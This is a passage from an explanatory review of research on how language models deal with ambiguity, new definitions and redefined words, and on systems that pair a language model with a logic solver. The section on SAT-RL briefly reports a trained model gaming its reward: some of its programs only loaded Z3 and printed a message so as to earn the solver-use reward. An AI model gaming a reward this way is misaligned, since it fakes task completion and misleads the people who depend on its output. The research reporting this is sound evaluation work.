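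To check that the numbers from late layers matter, the researchers copied them from one sentence into the other. About 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched its predictions for the source sentence, compared with 23% to 41% when they copied numbers from early layers. A high match is almost guaranteed for late layers, because the model computes its prediction directly from the final layer's numbers.

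Some of the sentences have a more serious problem. These models process text from left to right, so the numbers for a word can reflect only what came before it. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has processed only "The" when it reaches "bank", so nothing yet indicates a river. Any difference from the "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must therefore come from the preceding words, regardless of the meaning the model later assigns. Scott and colleagues compared their results with reordered sentences like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances, but this doesn't solve the problem for pairs whose clue comes after the ambiguous word.

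The study also included only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed. It therefore describes how these models separate two contexts, but can't show how often they choose the right meaning.

### Noticing an ambiguity

Models seem much worse at noticing ambiguity than at resolving it, although the evidence comes from older and smaller models. Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to test this in 2023, when they released AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs in which an ambiguity can change whether one sentence follows from the other. They concluded that language models did not handle ambiguity properly.

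Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, built a harder test from 40 ambiguous sentences. They changed a word or the word order to produce 1,529 sentences in total, 671 of them ambiguous. For example, replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" in the sentence about the man and the woman preserves the ambiguity, but replacing it with "book" removes it, since a book is not something people see with. They asked four open models with about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous.

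The table shows the models' accuracy in percent, including on AmbiEnt. "Sound" covers phrases like "ice cream" and "I scream". The last row is an estimate. Gemma answered "yes" to nearly everything, so its score is roughly the share of ambiguous sentences. A system that always answered "no" would get the rest right.

| Model | Word meaning | Sentence structure | Sound | AmbiEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
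| Qwen 2.5 | 49.1 | 43.6 | 78.1 | 69.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 64.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Gemma | 26.8 | 52.5 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Always "no" (estimate) | 73 | 48 | 75 | 70 |

On word meanings, all four models scored far below this estimate. On AmbiEnt, the best two only matched it, so their scores of about 70% are no evidence that they detected any ambiguity.

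Karamolegkou and colleagues also worded the question in eight different ways, which made a difference of less than 10 points on average. Changes to the sentences mattered more. Most models had the greatest trouble with random and rhyming replacements, which typically remove the ambiguity.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama and Gemma, and at some positions it separated ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 90% accuracy. This may mean that the models had information about the ambiguity but didn't use it. However, all 142 sentences were variants of the one about the telescope, so the classifier could have succeeded by learning which nouns refer to things people look through. To show that a model represents ambiguity in general, a tester would have to train the classifier on some kinds of sentence and test it on others.

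Poor results on this task don't imply poor reasoning. "Is this sentence ambiguous?" is a question about language, and many people who understand the telescope sentence in a story would have to think before answering.

### Asking when the text can't settle it

None of these tests let a model ask for clarification or decline to answer. Philippov and colleagues' three lexicographers could decline, and at least two of them did so on 27 words. For example, one sentence expresses the wish that political leaders were "mute", but the only meaning WordNet offers is being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. Those words were unusable as test items, but they would show whether a model objects when it should.

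Indirect evidence suggests that missing details cause more errors than ambiguous words. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six rewordings of each of 369,837 questions and sorted the questions by how many of the six answers were wrong. A language model labeled the questions for features such as negation. If a question contained a word with several meanings, its odds of being in a less reliable group were 1.10 times as high. The figure was 1.36 for negation and 2.38 for a lack of specificity. These are correlations, and they don't adjust for differences between the 13 datasets, some of which are harder than others. Still, the results fit the view that context usually resolves an ambiguous word but can't supply a measure that the writer left out.

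A tester could delete the first sentence of the Estmark item to test directly whether a system asks for clarification. "Which is larger, Hollin or Perrow?" then has two answers, and a good response would give both or ask which measure the user means. If the answer key accepted only "Hollin", it would reward the common-meaning shortcut and mark the better response wrong.

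## New definitions: using a concept the text has just introduced

A writer can prevent an ambiguity by defining the word. If the passage about Hollin and Perrow stated that "larger" means "having more people", a reader would only have to use that definition, rather than work out the measure from a comparison of two other states. It can be hard to tell whether a system has used a definition, because some definitions repeat what the system already knows.

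### Four kinds of definition

The table shows four kinds of definition that a passage might contain and how well a system could answer by relying on stored knowledge instead of the definition.

| Kind of definition | Example | What stored knowledge provides |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | "A tolm is a river with no bridges." | Nothing, unless the surrounding sentences hint at the meaning |
| Familiar word with a new meaning | "In this guide, 'lake' means a town with fewer than 1,000 residents." | A wrong answer |
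| Boundary | "Every river longer than 500 kilometers is major." | A good guess for very long and very short rivers |
| Common knowledge | "The population of a city is the number of people who live in it." | The right answer |

A definition that restates common knowledge is a poor test, because a system can ignore it and still answer correctly. On FictionalGeoQA, the neural model UnifiedQA did as well as the symbolic system PWL with definitions of this kind, but far worse with newly stated boundaries. Researchers can check whether a system uses a familiar definition by supplying a wrong one. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) varied the definitions of labels that models had to assign. On e-SNLI, where the labels describe how two sentences are related, the scores of Llama 3 and Mistral-7B at least doubled with better definitions. Phi-3's score changed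 by less than 5%, so it probably relied on label meanings it had already learned.

A definition's boundary is a better test if the passage includes cases close to it. If the rivers are 830 and 207 kilometers long, a system that associates "major" with "long" will pick the right one without using the 500-kilometer rule. It will probably fail if they are 830, 510 and 490 kilometers long, because only the first two count as major.

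An invented word has no stored meaning, but a system may be able to infer one from how the passage uses it. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences such as "Susie learned to dax last winter", where "dax" stands for "ski". The researchers gave models four example sentences for each of four new words, then asked which of the four words a further sentence contained. Llama-3 8B was right 71% of the time on one collection of text and 78% on another, compared with 25% for guessing. Small models trained specifically for this skill, on roughly as much text as a child hears in a year, did about as well. A passage meant to test an invented word's definition should therefore use the word as little as possible outside that definition.

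Redefinition, which gives a familiar word a new meaning, is the clearest of the four tests if the old and new meanings lead to different answers. A system that ignores the definition of "lake" above will name a body of water instead of a town, so the tester can see from the answer which meaning it used.

### Larger models that did worse

Redefined words seem to have given early language models more trouble than invented ones. The prompts in WinoDict, a test that Eisenschlos and colleagues published in 2023, define invented words and give familiar words new meanings. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model did worse on the redefined words than on the invented ones. InstructGPT had shown a similar pattern on PrOntoQA, doing slightly worse with false statements about real animals than with made-up words.

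The best-known early test is Redefine, from McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues' *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one item, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model has to choose between 4, which follows from the redefinition, and 3. The smallest model in every family did better than guessing, but in more than half of the families the largest model scored at or below the level of guessing. These largest models included PaLM and Chinchilla, the two largest in the study.

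Xudong Shen, who submitted the task, hypothesized that larger models are more confident of ordinary meanings, which makes those meanings harder to override. That fits the results for large models but doesn't explain how the smallest ones beat chance. The smallest models may have been copying from the prompt, which contains the digit 4 but not 3. A model that barely associates π with 3 could pick 4 because it has just appeared. If so, the small models were never better at using redefinitions, and the larger ones had only replaced copying with another shortcut, relying on the ordinary meaning.

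*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a follow-up experiment that used models with up to five times as much training computation. On some of the study's tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered. The researchers suggested that such tasks contain an easier, distracting task, which the largest models learn to ignore. In Redefine, the distracting task would be to recall the ordinary value of π.

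Similar failures occurred in computer code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on Python, in which "print" normally displays a value and "len" returns its length. The test program begins by swapping the two names, and the model must then complete a function that prints the length of x. The correct code is now len(print(x)), but models preferred the usual print(len(x)). Python's rules define exactly what the swapped names mean, so ambiguity in English can't explain this error.

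Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave new values to physical constants and units of measure and found that larger models performed worse than smaller ones. They also replaced one number the models knew with another, for example by giving π the value of the golden ratio. Larger models were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results but did not stop the models from falling back on memorized values.

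By early 2026, leading models could follow most simple redefinitions but not all. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, wrote 30 trick questions about digital logic, in which AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One question redefines AB as A + B and asks for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Substituting the new definition gives

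(A + B) + (A′ + B) = A + A′ + B = 1

The result is always true, because either A or "not A" must be true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct under the ordinary meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition here but rejected another, in which a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate, so a reader could reasonably suspect a mistake in the question.

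Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each answered six of the seven redefinition questions correctly (85.7%), and Gemini 3 Pro answered five (71.4%). Thota and colleagues describe the failures as systematic, but four errors in total are too few to establish that.

### Near-perfect scores on stated redefinitions

The evidence for the models of late 2026 is much better. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three recent models 1,244 redefinition items from *Inverse Scaling*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

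The researchers also asked the questions without the redefinitions. Both OpenAI models then used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so they had not been choosing the stranger answer regardless of the prompt.

These two models have almost none of the difficulty that PaLM and Chinchilla had with such questions. DeepSeek scored only 13 points above the 50% expected from guessing on two-choice items, so not all recent models have this ability. The items have been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on some of them.

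### When the definition is missing

In their main experiments, Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using common words with new meanings, made-up words, and common words with their usual meanings. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about how a text used these terms. The table shows the share of wrong answers without definitions.

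| Class of term | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common word | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was wrong on more than a third of the questions about redefined words because these questions left out a fact that the models needed. It had made almost no errors when the prompt stated the new meaning.

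A real distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor doesn't have to report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. But a model that receives only the reporting clause can't deduce that the list exists or what is on it. When asked whether the distributor has to report such misuse, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when it was also given the definition.

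A model fails at reasoning when it has the necessary facts and draws the wrong conclusion. Here the model drew a plausible conclusion from the word's usual meaning, and the answer was wrong only because of another part of the document. Marking this as a reasoning error would be like blaming someone for not applying the 400-kilometer rule to the Wulstershire question when they were never given the rule.

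Supplying the definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6% on a larger set of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies, which supports this explanation. Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own explanation of each term, without access to the source. With these explanations, its accuracy was only 70.8%, because they corrected 86 wrong answers but turned 79 right ones into errors. If the model had simply failed to think carefully enough about the words, its own explanations should have helped more.

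Missing definitions can't account for all the errors, since DeepSeek also got 14.8% of the questions about usual meanings wrong, but they are a good explanation for most of the difference between that figure and 44.2%. The lower error rates for invented words also make sense, because a model has no usual meaning to fall back on and has to rely on the surrounding text, which often contains enough clues.

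A careful reader would notice that a definition was missing, because "Trademarks" is capitalized in the contract and contracts usually define such terms. It is fair to criticize the models on this point, but noticing a missing definition is a different ability from using one. The questions also had no option to ask for the definition, so a model that noticed the gap still had to choose an answer.

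Wu and Xiao tested whether inconsistent answers or low confidence could indicate an error. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each of the 761 questions ten more times. It had originally answered 229 of them incorrectly, and for 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Its stated confidence did not help identify errors on questions with redefined words. A randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right answer about 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

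Definitions seemed to help less on 1,500 questions about real contracts, where they raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definitions, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but gave wrong answers to 83 questions it had previously answered correctly. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, such as an exhibit, that the model didn't receive.

The answer key may partly explain the smaller gain on the 1,500 questions, because a language model drafted it. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, and both agreed with the key on only 13, compared with 18 of 20 for the invented vocabularies. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The smaller gain is therefore weak evidence that models have trouble applying real contract definitions.

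### Using a definition when told to ignore it

A model that accepted every new definition would do very well on Redefine, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell when a new definition fits the context. A translation study by Wu, Court and Elsner gave new English meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. In one case, the prompt defines the word for "programmer" as "apple". Only the new meaning makes sense in a sentence about being ripe enough to eat, while a sentence about someone's career needs the old one.

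They introduced the definitions in five ways. One told the model to use the supplied meaning even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin. Another told it to use its knowledge of Mandarin and "ignore any newly created lexical rule", and then gave the new definition. The table shows the percentage of cases in which seven of the models used the supplied meaning under each of these two instructions when answering without written reasoning.

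| Model | Told to use it | Told to ignore it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 29.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.6 | 66.1 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 67B | 71.9 | 51.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 84.1 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 29.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.2 | 96.6 | 2.6 |

The two remaining models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, also used the supplied meaning more than half the time when told to ignore it, bringing the total to seven of the nine models. DeepSeek-LLM 7B is an exception only because it rarely used the supplied meanings at all.

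The last column is calculated by the same kind of subtraction as the selectivity measure in the car wash study. Gemma 3 27B scores among the best models in the "Told to use it" column, but it did nearly the same thing under the opposite instruction, so its high score is poor evidence that it was following instructions about the definition.

Half the sentences, such as "I became a car many years after graduating", made no sense with the old meaning, so a model might have used the new definition to interpret them even when told to ignore it. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which both meanings, such as "apple" and "red grape", fitted the sentence. When told to ignore the definitions, the nine models still used them 63.4% of the time on average, so the strange sentences can't be the whole explanation.

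Written reasoning had opposite effects on different models. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly selective. It never used the supplied meaning when told to ignore it, and used it more than 99% of the time under each of the other four introductions. Reasoning made the Qwen models less selective. Qwen3-8B's overall use of supplied meanings rose from 56.7% to 98.6%, and Qwen3-32B's from 88.4% to 99.6%, including cases where they should have ignored them.

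In each of the four open families, the larger model used the supplied meanings more often than the smaller one. This is the opposite of the trend on Redefine, but it isn't clearly an improvement, because the larger Llama and Gemma models also less often followed the instruction to ignore definitions.

The position of a definition also affected how often the models used it. When a prompt told them to ignore the definition but contained two copies of it side by side, they used the supplied meaning 61.9% of the time. They used it 77.8% of the time when one copy came before the task and the other after the sentence to translate. Moving a definition doesn't change what it means or whether it applies, so the difference looks more like an effect of nearby words than of understanding.

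Other results are harder to explain as blind copying. Across all five introductions, the models used the supplied meaning 85.9% of the time when the sentence supported it and 64.3% when the sentence supported the old meaning. Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered these figures to 75.3% and 39.4%. The models' choice of meaning sensibly depended more on the sentence when the wording was weaker.

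### How a later sentence changes a redefinition

The text that follows a definition can also affect whether a model uses it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then measured how likely it was to use either word to complete a sentence. They tested 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words.

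In their running example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the model must complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across such cases, the redefinition raised the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural completion (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

They then put one sentence between the redefinition and the sentence to complete. The sentences in the table illustrate the four types.

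| Sentence in between | What it suggests | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs." | "Letter" means mouse | Almost none |
| "The letter arrived on Monday." | "Letter" has its usual meaning | "Letter" becomes less likely but stays ahead |
| "The mouse eats crumbs." | "Mouse" has its usual meaning | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "She put a stamp on the mouse." | "Mouse" means letter | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |

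These sentences had little effect without a redefinition, so the model's response depended on how the sentence related to the redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a redefinition as evidence, which later text can revise, rather than as a fixed rule.

But "mouse" was always a correct completion, because the instruction says how to interpret "letter" and doesn't tell the model to stop using "mouse" for the animal. When "The mouse eats crumbs" puts "mouse" ahead again, the model has arguably returned to the better answer. The researchers acknowledge that interpreting a word differs from producing it. They also tried a prompt that told the model to change only its interpretation, and the general pattern stayed the same. The redefinition may therefore work partly by making "letter" more available as a next word.

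The study tested only one open model, which had to answer without reasoning, so its results can't establish whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra would be as easily swayed. It would be better to test any model's interpretation directly, for example by writing "The letter ate the cheese" after the redefinition and asking whether an animal ate the cheese.

### Telling copying from use

Whether copying from the prompt is a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. A translator with a company glossary is usually meant to copy the supplied term, but copying is a shortcut on a test of whether a system can reason with a new concept. In the item that redefines π as 462, a system can get the correct answer, 4, either by working out the first digit of the new value or by copying the first digit in the prompt. Asking for π + 1 would be better, because the answer, 463, doesn't appear in the prompt.

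Copying could also have inflated the benefit of definitions in Wu and Xiao's experiments, and they checked for this with a simple program. Without using the question, the program chose the answer option with the largest share of its words in an explanation drafted from the source definition. It picked the correct option for 68.6% of 456 questions about the invented vocabularies, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

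On 180 questions where this kind of word matching did not point to the correct option, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy still rose from 61.7% to 91.1% when it received the source definition. Word matching therefore can't explain most of the improvement, although other clues in the wording might explain some of it.

A test can separate copying from use by asking about a consequence that the text doesn't state, and by including a case where the definition doesn't apply. Take this invented passage:

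> In this guide, "lake" means a town with fewer than 1,000 residents. Tarrow has 800 residents and Lindmouth has 4,000. Lindmouth is next to Silver Water, a large body of fresh water.

"What does 'lake' mean in this guide?" tests only copying. The table compares four strategies on three better questions, with ✗ marking a wrong answer:

- **A:** Which place does the guide call a lake?
- **B:** If 300 people move from Lindmouth to Tarrow, which places will the guide call lakes?
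- **C:** A visitor who hasn't read the guide wants to swim in a lake. Which place should they go to?

| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the definition where it applies | Tarrow | None | Silver Water |
| Always use the ordinary meaning | Silver Water ✗ | Silver Water ✗ | Silver Water |
| Name the first place after the definition | Tarrow | Tarrow ✗ | Tarrow ✗ |
| Use the definition everywhere | Tarrow | None | Tarrow ✗ |

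Question B detects the copying strategy because Tarrow would then have 1,100 residents, a number that isn't in the passage. Question C detects a system that applies the definition to everyone. Most of the models in the translation study made a similar mistake by using definitions they should have ignored.

Question B also requires addition, so a system could fail it for reasons unrelated to the definition. The tester should also ask a matching question without the redefined word: "If 300 people move from Lindmouth to Tarrow, which towns will have fewer than 1,000 residents?" A system that answers this correctly but still calls Tarrow a lake can do the arithmetic, so its error must come from how it handles the definition.

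## Systems that join a language model to a logic solver

In a translate-then-solve design, a language model writes the problem in a formal language and a logic solver works out the answer. This is one way to make sure that a system applies the definitions and rules it is given, because the solver can do nothing else. PWL and the systems built on Boxer split the work similarly, but they used specialized parsers instead of a general language model.

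Take a problem of three sentences: "River Elsuir is 207 kilometers long. Every river that is shorter than 400 kilometers is not major. Every river that is not major is closed to ferries." The question is whether River Elsuir is closed to ferries. The language model first writes each sentence as facts or rules:

| Sentence | Formal version |
|---|---|
| River Elsuir is 207 kilometers long. | `river(elsuir). length(elsuir, 207).` |
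| Every river that is shorter than 400 kilometers is not major. | `-major(X) :- river(X), length(X, L), L < 400.` |
| Every river that is not major is closed to ferries. | `closed(X) :- river(X), -major(X).` |

The sign `:-` means "if", and the minus sign is classical negation. The model writes the question as a query, `closed(elsuir)`. The solver finds that 207 is less than 400, so the second line gives `-major(elsuir)`, and the third line gives `closed(elsuir)`. This matches the query, so the system answers "yes".

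Unless the solver has a bug, a wrong answer can come only from a mistake in translating the passage or the question, or from the last step, where the system might treat "no proof found" as "no". The solver can also reject a badly formed line or run out of time, but the user can see when that happens. The design guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas mean the same thing as the sentences.

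An unfaithful translation can even produce the right answer. If the model drops "not" from both rules, the two mistakes cancel out and the solver still proves that River Elsuir is closed. Mistakes also canceled out for the system that ignored every "not" in the Wulstershire question. As with PWL, a tester can still find the translation mistakes by reading the formulas.

### GPT-3 and answer set programming

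Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) ran an early large test of the design in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*. They joined GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to a solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming based on the stable models described earlier. A few examples in the prompt showed GPT-3 how to turn sentences into facts. It handled varied wording well, turning both "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock" into `top_right("C", "D")`.

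The researchers wrote the rules themselves. One rule computes an object's position by adding an offset to another object's position. If C is to the top right of D, and E is to the left of C, the solver can place D at (0, 0), which puts C at (1, 1) and E at (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 1), directly above D.

They used this rule on StepGame, where a system has to combine up to ten such statements and ignore irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on StepGame and on bAbI, the set of short artificial stories.

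| Test | GPT-3 with written reasoning | GPT-3 with solver | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, all 20 tasks | 86.2 | 99.99 | 99.85 |
| StepGame, 1 statement | 61.0 | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| StepGame, 3 statements | 30.0 | 89.1 | 92.0 |
| StepGame, 5 statements | 35.0 | 92.9 | 70.3 |

With the solver, accuracy stayed about the same as the chain of statements grew, probably because a longer chain only gives GPT-3 more sentences to translate one by one. The largest gain on bAbI was in finding a route between rooms, where GPT-3 scored 28.7% with written reasoning and 100% with the solver.

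The trained system's lead on short StepGame chains is misleading. Yang and colleagues examined 1,000 of their own system's answers and found 108 that disagreed with the dataset. The dataset was wrong in 107 of these. In one story, J was to the right of Y, but the dataset gave "right" as Y's position relative to J. If about a tenth of the labels are wrong, a system can score 98.6% only by reproducing most of the errors, which the trained system had apparently learned to do.

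CLUTRR is a set of questions about family relationships in short stories whose sentences crowd workers wrote. The system gave the expected answer on 363 of 400 items from a corrected version. Yang and colleagues attribute 16 of the other 37 results to errors in the data and 21 to GPT-3's translations. In one case, GPT-3 turned a sentence in which Watt and Celestine ask their mother a question into the claim that one of them is the other's mother. Yang and colleagues also found that two bAbI questions were ambiguous. Since they looked for errors only where their system disagreed with the label, they would have missed any item where the label was wrong and the system gave the same answer.

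The system scored 100% on all eight parts of gSCAN, a test in which an agent on a grid has to carry out commands such as "pull a yellow small cylinder hesitantly". Three earlier systems had scored almost zero on one of the parts. However, GPT-3 only had to translate the commands, because an ordinary program supplied the facts about the grid.

These results are good evidence that a 2022-era language model could translate simple sentences, but weaker evidence that the combined system could handle a new domain by itself. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the system needs no retraining, but people did much of the adapting that a neural model would have to do through training. They had to choose the rules and write new prompts for each dataset. When GPT-3 failed to translate clock positions into directions, the researchers added a list of all twelve to the prompt.

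### Tests that a prover helps to write

Researchers can also use solvers to create test questions. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem prover Prover9 to build the ProverQA dataset. The program starts with a conclusion, such as "Sawyer is a successful dancer", and picks a rule that could lead to it. Prover9 works out which facts the rule requires, and the program then picks rules that could lead to those facts, and so on. A language model turns the finished proof into sentences that fit a short background story.

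The program shuffles the sentences and adds two kinds of distractor. Some are facts about someone else, such as "Alice is a poet". Others are about the right person but leave a conclusion uncertain. The 1,500 problems are split equally into three groups, with one or two steps, three to five, and six to nine. The possible answers are "true", "false" and "uncertain", so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

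With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 94.2% on the easy problems, 79.4% on the medium ones and 50.0% on the hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.2%, 83.6% and 56.4%. Both models are from 2024. Removing the distractors raised GPT-4o's score on the hard problems to 57.4%, and putting the sentences in the order of the proof raised it further, to 62.4%.

Some apparent failures may be correct answers to badly translated problems. In one hard example from Qi and colleagues, the passage establishes that a dog named Buster is obedient and includes the sentence "Buster is either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both." The official proof concludes from this that Buster is not playful, and then that he is loving. But "not necessarily both" allows him to be both, so the answer to the English question should be "uncertain". The underlying formula evidently meant "not both", and the language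 model mistranslated it.

A worked example in their prompts has a worse problem: it implies that a woman named Paola is not skilled in mathematics, but another sentence states that she is. Their automatic check on translations looks for the right names and properties in each sentence, so it can't catch a mistranslated "or". Two examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that the English version of a generated test needs checking too, because a prover guarantees only the answer to the formulas.

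Fine-tuning on separately generated problems of this kind raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the hard set from 33.6% to 68.2%. Some of that gain could come from learning what the dataset's odd phrases are supposed to mean. But the model also improved by 5 to 9 points on three other logic datasets, where knowing those phrases would help little, so it must have learned something more general as well.

### When a solver helps

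Qi and colleagues tested language models only on their own, without a solver. Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens (2025), in *VERUS-LM*, compared the same model with and without one, using 115 questions they wrote on topics such as investment and irrigation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 66.7% alone and 91.8% when it translated the problems for a solver called IDP-Z3.

One topic was body mass index (BMI), tested once with the real definition and once with an invented formula and ranges. Gemini alone scored 66.7% with the real definition and 50% with the invented one. With the solver, it scored 88.9% and 83.3%. The percentages suggest about 18 questions per version, so Gemini's drop from 66.7% to 50% is only three questions, too few to support Callewaert and colleagues' conclusion that the model can't reason with a new definition. The solver's advantage on the invented version, about 15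 correct answers to 9, is better supported.

A solver can also reduce accuracy substantially. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o either reason in writing or write a program for a solver. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

| Test | What it requires | Written reasoning | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Matching people, houses and pets from clues | 28.2 | 71.7 |
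| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 94.6 | 87.7 |
| EntailmentBank | Combining everyday facts | 81.8 | 27.4 |

A ZebraLogic puzzle states everything the solver needs but has a huge number of possible arrangements, which solvers are very good at searching. Even on these puzzles, scores depended on how the program was written. GPT-4o scored 71.7% when the prompt included an example of a well-written program and 38.1% when it didn't.

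Solving EntailmentBank problems takes little search, but the texts leave out facts that any reader would supply. For example, if a passage states that the town of Tarrow lies on the coast and that seaside towns flood, a reader will conclude that Tarrow floods, but a solver can do so only if the language model writes a rule that towns on the coast are seaside towns. He and Wang found that GPT-4o often failed to include such unstated information in its programs, although the model could use that information when reasoning in words.

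The choice of solver also matters. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of Z3, Pyke and Prover9 in which the share of translations that ran varied substantially between solvers and was closely tied to answer accuracy.

A translation that runs can still be wrong. Callewaert and colleagues had their system repair formulas that the solver rejected or found contradictory. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, this raised the share of usable translations from 60.2% to 98.7%, but total accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 68.4%. Fewer than half of the repaired translations therefore led to the right answer. Callewaert and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check whether a translation is faithful.

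### Solvers and the models of 2026

A comparison from October 2026 includes more recent models. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write programs for solvers such as Z3. They trained it on SAT-Bench, a set of generated puzzles about whether several conditions can all hold at once. They then tested it on new SAT-Bench puzzles and on Enigmata, a collection of other puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent. The larger models had their reasoning set to "high" and apparently had no solver.

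| System | SAT-Bench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to use code of any kind | 83.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to use solvers | 97.2 | 59.9 |

The small model with solvers beat both larger models on the kind of puzzle it had trained on, but lost to both by more than 10 points on other kinds. The rise from 14.1% to 97.2% overstates the solvers' contribution, because the untrained model gave fewer than 20% of its answers in a format the scoring program could read. The fairest comparison is between the two trained versions, where training to use solvers added 12 to 14 points.

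Sun and Meel give no results for Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna with a solver, so the table can't show how much one would help them. A solver could raise either model's SAT-Bench score by at most 8 points. Harder puzzles leave more room for improvement. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a test from October 2026 in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each tried 50 very hard Sudoku puzzles without a solver. At least 31 of the 150 attempts ended without an answer because of a length limit or a technical error, and 19 of the completed grids broke one of Sudoku's basic rules. A solver with the rules written correctly wouldn't produce grids that break them.

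Each SAT-Bench puzzle comes with the formula that generated it, so Sun and Meel could also check whether the translations were faithful. They used Z3 to look for a situation in which the original formula and the model's have different truth values. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

The training normally rewarded the model for equivalent formulas as well as for correct answers. Without the first reward, the model still answered 91.2% of the puzzles correctly, but only 80.6% of its formulas were equivalent to the originals. So in at least about a tenth of cases, it reached the right answer without a faithful translation. Some of its programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so, which was enough to earn the reward for using a solver.

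An untrained model can also fail to use its solver. In an experiment from *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a small model with instructions for using Z3 made no successful query on any of 1,000 logic puzzles. It still got 24.6% of them right through its own written reasoning, so a correct answer from such a system doesn't show that the solver produced it.

### Valid rules, wrong symbols

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, and translate-then-solve is one kind. In another kind, the network learns its symbols during training, such as labels for the objects in an image. Fixed rules then turn these symbols into an answer. Training rewards correct answers but gives no direct feedback on whether the labels are correct.

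Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that such a system can follow every rule and give every training answer correctly while its symbols mean the wrong things. They call this a reasoning shortcut. The term is slightly confusing, because the reasoning from the symbols is valid. Formally, a system has learned a reasoning shortcut if

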